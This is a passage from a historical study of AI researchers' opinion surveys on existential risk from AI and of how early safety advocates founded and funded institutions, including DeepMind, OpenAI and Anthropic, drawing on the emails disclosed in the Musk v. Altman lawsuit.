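Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but he spoke only for himself. If most AI researchers had studied the danger and rejected it, their judgment would be strong evidence against the early advocates, few of whom worked in the field. Their silence would mean little if most had never thought about it. They may also have shared some of the worry without saying so, which only a survey would reveal.

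### Two early polls and a quarrel

Nick Bostrom helped run the first of these surveys, a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 of about 550 people replied, or 31%. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

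Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, giving an average of 18% to "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. That average depends heavily on who was in the sample. The largest group, who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford, gave it 24%, while the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave it 8%. People who attend AGI conferences are not typical of AI researchers, but the most cited authors who replied did not dismiss the risk either.

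Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought such samples were misleading. In 2016 he polled 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a title given to distinguished researchers, and 80 (41%) answered. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two figures and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The article ran under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

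Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but not whether it would be dangerous. A Fellow who expected it in 30 years and was terrified had to give the same answer as one who expected it in 300 years and was not. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm in their survey. Dafoe and Russell are right about the headline, but the poll is still good evidence about timing. It had a higher response rate than any later survey described here, and a quarter of a distinguished group thought superintelligence would never arrive.

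### The AI Impacts series

The longest series of surveys began in 2016 under Katja Grace, who leads a research project called AI Impacts. She and her colleagues published the first as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and 352 replied, or about 22%.

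*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces the main question about outcomes, which asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. The term here means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, so the two sets of dates are not comparable. Respondents divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2016 the median probability for the worst outcome was 5%. In the same survey, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

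A year after Ng's remark, a typical respondent gave a one in 20 chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. That doesn't fit the idea that the field had examined the concern and rejected it.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The team invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

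| Survey | Year of polling | Answers analysed | Response rate | Chance of an extremely bad outcome or extinction | Even odds of human-level AI or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% | 18% (mean) | 2040–2050 |
| Etzioni | 2016 | 80 | 41% | Not asked | Most said more than 25 years |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 22% | 5% (median) | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10% (median) | 2059 |
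| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10% (median) | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (median) | 2042 |

The date by which AI researchers expected human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval. By the end of 2024, researchers expected human-level AI to be 18 years away, compared with 45 in 2016.

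Researchers now expected advanced AI 12 years sooner, but their estimates of harm did not rise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, found that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Some of the fall may be due to a change in the sample, since Grace widened the invitations from two publication venues to six. Support for more safety research grew more steadily, reaching 72% in 2024.

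Because the fourth survey took so long to appear, it predates all the incidents and warnings of 2026. The newer polls are less useful. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews in which 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, covers what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the poll had only 103 respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a more careful study, in which 272 experts judged the risks over three rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. However, a loss of more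 than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a bad cyberattack could cause that.

### Why both 5% and 10% are in circulation

Besides the question with five outcomes, Grace's surveys include a direct question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her defence of the method, explains that each respondent sees one of three versions at random. In 2023 the median estimates were 5% that future AI advances will cause such an outcome, 10% that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause it, and 5% that future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years.

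These answers can't all be right, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

In 2024 the median for the general version rose to 10% as well. A small shift in answers can double the median in this way, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the answers cluster at 5% and 10%. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more, the median is likely to be 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. Portfolio reports that 51% did in 2024, across the three versions combined. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3% in 2024.

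People who quote the question often forget that it covers both extinction and futures in which humans survive without power over their own affairs. On TVW, Washington State's public affairs network, for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". Grace says she doesn't know how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and she sees some evidence that the share is low.

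### What wording and non-response can do

Small changes in wording can move the dates by decades. Researchers in the 2024 survey answered 2042 to a question about when machines could do every task, but 2098 to one about when every occupation could be automated. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should come soon after the first, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap.

Estimates of the probability of disaster may be just as unstable. Grace discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than estimates given as percentages. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would write 0% or 1% when asked for a percentage, not 5%.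 This is a reasonable defence of the median, but it doesn't show how confident anyone is in that number.

Some researchers object to the surveys themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam said he regretted taking part in 2023 because the questions called for speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, complained in the same article that the questions focus on how much to worry and neglect careful analysis of the risks.

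A more familiar worry is that frightened people are more willing to answer surveys. The people running the surveys also belong to the early advocates' circle, or are close to it, so their invitations might attract sympathisers. Who answers can certainly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a version of Grace's question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and their median answer before the event was about 50%.

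Grace has better evidence than her critics usually acknowledge against the charge that researchers worried about AI were more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. In 2022 she varied the logos on the invitations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's on some, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

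None of this rules out bias, since 85% to 90% of those invited don't reply. But the bias would have to be large to change the overall conclusion. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as the rest to respond in 2024, their true share would be 34% instead of 51%. The median would then fall below 10%, but a third of the field would still see a serious risk.

### The survey in which 3% named extinction

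In one large survey, however, few AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. In response to another question, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

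The team, from University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had written online preprints. Its 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, a lower proportion than in any of Grace's surveys. The paper reports no check on whether these people differed from the rest of those invited.

The 3% figure is easy to misread. With so many categories, no worry could score very high, and the most common one made up only about a tenth of the answers. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because another 4.0% of answers expressed worry about alignment and control. Even together, the two categories cover at most 7.4%.

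Grace's 2024 survey also found that many researchers thought an AI disaster possible but were more often concerned about other harms. Of the respondents, 83% had substantial or extreme concern that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46% had that level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Half put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

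O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a corrective to Grace's survey, which they think treats researchers as if they could see the future. But the two surveys measure different things, and a list of researchers' top worries can't show how likely they think extinction is. The list is a better guide to what they will work on, which matters more than their probability estimates for explaining the field's slow response.

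### Polite indifference

David Krueger, who was starting a doctorate in machine learning around 2016, recalls that open mockery had mostly given way to courtesy by then. When strangers at conferences asked about his work, he told them he was trying to prevent AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would call this cool and mention their own specialism, such as computer vision. If he asked whether the prospect worried them, they said not really, since they mostly thought about their own research. He felt they were humouring him as they would a member of a cult.

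This is one man's recollection about ten years later, and he was already convinced of the danger, but it fits the surveys of the time surprisingly well. A researcher who would write 5% on a survey might still avoid talking about the risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* offers an explanation: most machine learning researchers have no settled belief about an AI catastrophe that a probability could express, so they give a number only when surveyed. If so, "quietly shared the concern" is too generous a description of the field in 2016, because most researchers seem to have granted that the danger was possible and then ignored it.

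### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun led the revival of neural networks that made modern AI possible, and they later shared the Turing Award for it. Krueger remembers all three playing down the risk in the years after *Superintelligence*, although Bengio soon conceded that a few people should probably think about it.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and no longer did. He gave a technical reason as well. He had long assumed that making computer models more like the brain would make them better, and he now suspected that the digital kind already had an advantage. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, whereas people have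 to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. By September 2026 he was telling the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023. He explained that ChatGPT and its successor had made him revise his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to five to 20 years. He also wrote that he had found it hard to accept that his life's work might do great harm.

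Hinton and Bengio were moved by the performance of working systems and the timelines it implied, not by the arguments about goals and drives, which had been in print for years. LeCun saw the same systems and was not persuaded. TVW reports his view that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the greater danger. The fact that two of the three changed their minds is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real, but their reasons are useful evidence about why they had not acted earlier.

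### Why the field was slow to respond

Some people think AI researchers distrusted talk of superintelligence because they remembered failed hype, which is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Researchers had made extravagant promises before, and funders had cut them off in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. In the London survey, 5.1% of answers named hype as the main worry, more than named existential risk. That shows a dislike of hype in 2024, but doesn't tell us what people remembered in 2014. Hinton and Russell both lived through the second collapse and still warned about the dangers of AI.

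Career incentives have somewhat more support as an explanation. Krueger thinks the pioneers of deep learning did not want to hear that their work might be dangerous just as it was succeeding, and Bengio's account of his own reluctance supports this. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. But Karanam notes that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. In 2026, company employees have also been among the most outspoken about the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies, several of whom talk openly about extinction. The interviewers admit that they found people through their own contacts, so the series shows only that working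 for an AI company does not stop everyone from speaking out.

Distrust of outsiders played a part in how researchers received Bostrom. Krueger recalls colleagues dismissing his book as "philosophy". They also discounted Russell, although he had co-written the standard AI textbook, by classing him with the old-fashioned AI that came before machine learning. So they seem to have regarded anyone outside machine learning as an outsider, even someone who worked in AI.

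Such a boundary keeps people inside it from reading what is written outside. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. A single survey can't show whether reading the arguments made people worried or whether people who were already worried went looking for them.

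The lack of experiments to run explains the change of tone around 2016 better than any of these. Krueger dates it to the first workshop on the subject at a major machine learning conference and to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gave researchers something to publish on. Opinions about the danger hardly moved in those years. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016 and still 5% in 2023. (Elon Musk's money and the founding of OpenAI arrived at about the same time, so the paper can't take all the credit.)

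The best-supported explanation for researchers' lack of interest is that they expected advanced AI to be decades away. Etzioni's poll and the 2016 survey's median estimate of 2061 both show long timelines, and Hinton and Bengio each gave shorter ones as a reason for speaking out. Expected dates also moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, when many researchers were making public statements. But a doctoral student in 2016 could expect to be alive in 2061, so long timelines alone don't explain why the people Krueger met at conferences were so incurious about advanced AI.

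## How a small group built institutions, from letters, grants and founding documents

In 2014 hardly any university or company employed people to work on keeping very capable machines under control. Most AI researchers were uninterested, so the early advocates had to raise their own money and create their own jobs. Funders published their reasons for making grants, conference organisers published their programmes, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made hundreds of pages of private emails and messages public. Many of these documents date from before anyone knew how things would turn out, so they are better evidence of what people were thinking than interviews given ten years later.

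### An institute, an Oxford office and a website

The Singularity Institute spent its early years on theory that few outsiders read. The Singularity Summit, a public conference the Institute held every year from 2006, probably mattered more, because it put Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle in touch with investors and working scientists. The Institute sold the Summit at the end of 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) early in 2013.

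From 2005, the Future of Humanity Institute let Nick Bostrom hire philosophers and mathematicians as Oxford researchers, which made their papers harder to dismiss than those of a Californian charity. The university closed the institute in April 2024, after several years in which the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Its founders included Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees, the astronomer who had once placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the visionary fringe.

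Most recruits came through LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky started in 2009. For more than two years he had written essays on reasoning, often one a day, for *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where he debated Robin Hanson. He had come to believe that people rejected his argument about AI because of general mistakes in thinking, and he set out to correct those first. Readers could therefore come for the psychology or the probability theory and encounter the argument about AI later. Nate Soares, who was running MIRI by 2015, first came across its ideas by reading the site.

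None of this paid for much research. The large donors came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It took shape in Oxford from 2009, partly among the same people. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and co-founded Giving What We Can, one of the movement's first organisations. Effective altruists commonly rank a cause by how large the problem is, how few people are working on it and how much good extra work would do. The risk of human extinction from AI, which almost nobody was studying, scored very high on the first two. Its score on the third was open to Andrew Ng's objection that the problem, like overpopulation on Mars, was too distant to work on productively.

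The groups had one weakness in common, which was that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Max Tegmark and his colleagues at the new Future of Life Institute planned a conference to bring the two sides together, and they began by choosing the hosts. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 members of the scientific committee, including Stuart Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was on the committee. An AI researcher who received an invitation would have seen the names of colleagues, with Tallinn and the Cambridge centre mentioned as sponsors.

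The organisers kept journalists out and barred guests from repeating what anyone said. The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* notes that they also told the public nothing until the event was over. As a result, researchers could attend without appearing to endorse anything.

The organisers were just as careful with the programme. The guests met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. They spent Saturday mostly on overviews and the economics of automation, and Sunday morning on when human-level AI might arrive. In a programme note, the organisers put off all questions about whether machines would have goals until four o'clock on Sunday. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman then spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. On Monday morning the guests discussed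 law, including liability for self-driving cars.

The caption to the group photograph names about 80 people, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI that December, and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun appear in neither the caption nor the booklet of participants' biographies (Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015)). The advocates had reached the leaders of the AI field, but the three best-known figures in deep learning, the method behind the field's recent progress, were absent.

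Shortly after the conference, the Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists heads of AI research from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the signatories. Their signatures are evidence that they thought such research was worth doing, but poor evidence that they feared superintelligence, because someone who thought it was nonsense could still want AI systems to do what people intend.

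Musk treated the letter as an endorsement. On 15 January he promised the Institute $10 million, and *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Kumar, writing for the Institute, also says that the researchers' agreement moved Musk to give. But Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 and had just spoken in the session on superintelligence, so he hardly needed persuading. The letter more likely gave him a respectable way to spend money on that concern.

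### The 37 projects

The Institute offered $6 million of Musk's money in a first round, and nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July it announced 37 winners, including a MIRI project on superintelligent systems, studies of autonomous weapons and the economics of automation, a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre, and Katja Grace's AI Impacts, whose surveys people in the field still quote. Kumar puts the total at about $7 million, while the Institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

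The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff explain that they reviewed the applications, found good ones that the Institute would have to reject, and added $1,186,000. The grant also let the Institute fund shorter projects and still use all of Musk's money, which he required it to spend evenly over three years.

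One of the reviewers was Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who was then a colleague of Ng's at Baidu. He later co-founded Anthropic.

The Institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants complained to Open Philanthropy that such sums were hardly worth the effort of applying, and some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. This flaw in the process looks worse now than it did then, because deep learning had produced ChatGPT within eight years.

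Open Philanthropy also disclosed its staff's ties to the applicants. Five applicants had connections with the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the staff involved in the decision had worked. MIRI had submitted two proposals. Its former director now worked at GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The applicants and funders came from a small circle, but the ties don't show favouritism, because a panel of outside experts chose the winners.

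### Open Philanthropy's bet

Open Philanthropy's main donors were Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy listed AI as a priority among global catastrophic risks in March 2015 and made a larger commitment in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who had attacked the Singularity Institute's case four years earlier and now ran Open Philanthropy, announced that AI would take more of its senior staff's time that year than any other cause. He gave his reasons at length in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

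Karnofsky based the case on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. If the work is useful only when such AI arrives in that time, then at a 10% chance the stakes must be ten times those of an ordinary cause for the two to be equally worthwhile. He thought the stakes were more than ten times those of anything in his programme on US policy.

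This argument is more modest than Bostrom's. Karnofsky expected AI to do good on balance and thought that existing systems posed none of the dangers he had in mind. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, since people would take steps to prevent one, but he was still concerned because the chance was not negligible and the damage could be enormous. He also worried that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse AI, a risk the early advocates had said much less about.

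He had long doubted that anyone could do useful work so early, but he said two things had changed his mind. He put the chance of advanced AI within 20 years at 10%, which made it less likely that the methods of the time would be obsolete by the time they mattered. He had also talked to researchers about specific technical problems and come to think that some were worth working on no matter when advanced AI arrived. He argued that even if the research came to nothing, it would train people who would be needed later.

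Before announcing the decision, his team asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, making a special effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than expected. Most of the researchers had thought little about the subject but were broadly supportive, which is close to what Grace's first survey found that year. However, a few prominent people whom the team suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk.

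Karnofsky openly worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber". He also feared that alarming press coverage would lead governments to regulate AI too soon, which he thought would probably do more harm than good. Elsewhere in the post he warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions, but he did not list among his main reservations the possibility that he and his allies might help start such a race.

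By May 2024 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) counted more than 240 grants in its AI programme, which varied widely in size. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University that advises policymakers in Washington. In 2017 it had given OpenAI $30 million over three years, almost as much as Musk ever did, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy said the main benefit would come from the partnership and the influence it brought. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI by then.

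### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders were concerned about safety before they started the company. Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. In 2011, a year after he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, he told an interviewer on LessWrong that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

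Some of DeepMind's early funding also came from the advocates. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel at the time of the 2010 Singularity Summit, when he was already paying for much of the Singularity Institute's work. He became one of their first major investors. Tallinn invested as well. Musk also bought a stake, and said in 2014 that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology rather than for a return. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders reportedly insisted that Google set up an ethics board.

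People concerned about AI safety were part of DeepMind from the start, but their involvement did not keep the company independent. Its sale to Google gave others a reason to start a rival.

### OpenAI, as its founders described it to each other

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave that reason in the first email of the series, which he sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. In that case, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

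Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes what followed, exhibit by exhibit. In June Altman suggested a laboratory of seven to ten people to build the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people, including Moskovitz, decide how to use the technology when that was not obvious. Musk agreed to everything. In October Altman added a safety board, initially himself and Musk, which would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. By November he wanted the by-laws to require the board's consent before any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity was released.

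Musk wrote that month that if he really believed AI was perhaps the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". The following April he asked the head of the chip company Nvidia for an early supercomputer. He said OpenAI wanted to develop safe AGI and was "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

In these emails, the founders worried mostly about who would control AI, a different danger from Bostrom's. Musk contrasted his plan with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that at the trial he traced OpenAI to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting human survival ahead of AI's. Musk had told this story before the trial, but the surviving emails begin with a proposal from Altman, whose remedy was to distribute AI widely. That does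 nothing to stop a badly designed machine from escaping control, and it might make such a machine harder to stop.

Fear of falling behind soon led OpenAI's founders to reconsider its non-profit structure. In December 2016, a year after OpenAI was incorporated, Musk wrote to colleagues at another of his companies that DeepMind was moving very fast and that the non-profit form "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". The next summer the founders discussed creating a for-profit company. One draft would have given Musk just over 51% of the shares, and he told the others that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly.

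Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected on 20 September 2017. They reminded Musk that OpenAI's aim was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create, and said the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator. They asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

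Elon Musk left OpenAI in 2018. OpenAI says he left because he did not get majority equity and full control. His emails from that January show a different, or perhaps additional, reason. He thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

### How the lawsuit ended

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI "stole a charity" by moving to a structure with a for-profit arm. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's non-profit.

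On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland decided after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. The court dismissed his claim against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, on the same ground. *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (SFist, 2026) reports that an antitrust claim was still open that day.

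Musk said he would appeal and complained, correctly, that nobody had ruled on the merits (The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, since Musk had founded his own AI company in 2023, but the jury's finding on the deadline doesn't establish that either. Readers have to judge from the exhibits whether OpenAI kept to its founding purpose.

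### Anthropic

In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. The public record here is thinner, and consists mainly of what the founders have said since. In a 2023 statement on safety, the company argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so an organisation that puts safety first has to build them. It acknowledged that building them could speed up progress in AI, and said it had kept the first version of its model Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for research because it wanted to avoid this.

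Anthropic also has clear ties to the early advocates' network. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, now works there.

In May 2015 Altman concluded that AGI was coming anyway, so it was better for people with the right priorities to build it than to leave it to Google. Six years later the founders of Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about a field that now included OpenAI. Any group that distrusts the existing laboratories can reason this way, but each one that acts on it adds a competitor, which may leave every laboratory with less time even if the new one is more careful than the others.

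### Whether the advocates sped up the race

Altman made the charge himself on Twitter in February 2023, writing that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone would engage with the subject, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent 20 years trying to prevent a catastrophe, but the claim about DeepMind's funding fits the story of its meeting with Thiel.

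Some of the advocates' own readers agree. In the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong post that collects the emails from the lawsuit, one reader writes that DeepMind had faced no real competition and that Musk's support for OpenAI ended up "dramatically heating up the race for AGI". Another thinks the founders made things much worse by joining an arms race to steer it, when they could have declined to take part.

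A third commenter doubts that the quarrel with Page was decisive, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing they can find and believe they will do it better than anyone else. The commenter thinks that if Page had been more tactful, Musk would have found some other fault with Google and started a laboratory anyway. This is speculation, but the emails give it some support. Musk also distrusted Hassabis, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and by 2017 Musk's own colleagues suspected him of wanting the same control that he feared others would have.

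Better evidence for the reply comes from the work of people who had no interest in the advocates' arguments. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all hiring deep learning researchers by 2014, for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its rivals depend on. Sutskever was already a leading researcher at Google before he joined OpenAI, so the advocates did not bring him into AI, though they may have changed what he worked on. If OpenAI had never existed, somebody would very probably have built large language models.

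Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had a capable chatbot of its own but had held it back from the public. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, both Google and Anthropic had put competing products on the market. This sequence suggests that OpenAI sped up at least the public release of chatbots. It is much less clear whether it also brought forward the underlying research, or by how many years.

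Even a few years of acceleration could cancel the benefit of early safety work. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, eight years of early work, counted at half value, lowered the chance of being late from 30% to 20%. Suppose the same advocacy also brought the whole window for dangerous AI forward by four years, to 2021 through 2061. The work would still be ready in 2033, but that would now be 12 years into the 40-year window, so the chance of being late would return to 30%.

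The other half of the reply, that the laboratories would have cared less about safety without the advocates, can't be dismissed. Legg was interested in the danger before DeepMind existed, and Altman's first plans for OpenAI included a safety board. Facebook built its AI laboratory without the advocates and put it under LeCun, who thinks the risk of takeover is overblown. But good intentions at the founding don't guarantee precautions ten years later. OpenAI's founders began to doubt the non-profit form within about a year because they thought they were losing to DeepMind, and a company valued at $852 billion also has investors to satisfy. How much of its original concern a laboratory keeps depends partly on how hard it has to compete, and the advocates helped create the competition.

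The charge therefore seems strongest against the people who started and funded OpenAI, and fairly strong for DeepMind's first years, when money for AGI was scarce. It is a weak explanation of the general boom. It also applies less to some of those who gave warnings than to others. Bostrom wrote a book, which Altman read before he helped start OpenAI. A writer bears some responsibility for foreseeable uses of an argument, but less than the person who acts on it.

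The emails are good evidence of the founders' motives because they wrote them to each other without expecting a court to read them. They show that the founders feared a Google monopoly from the start and continued to fear it. But Altman was also recruiting Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, so he had good reason to emphasize the danger. Musk wrote that the whole point of the first press release was to attract talent, so the public mission statement was partly meant to recruit staff. The litigants also chose which documents to submit to the court, and the founders did much of their talking by phone or in person.

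We can't tell from the emails what would have happened if no one had written them. The founders were poor judges of what would happen even when they had all the facts. In January 2018 Musk knew OpenAI's staff, finances and plans and was sure it would fail against Google, but it released ChatGPT less than five years later.

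## Which parts of today's agenda come from the early work

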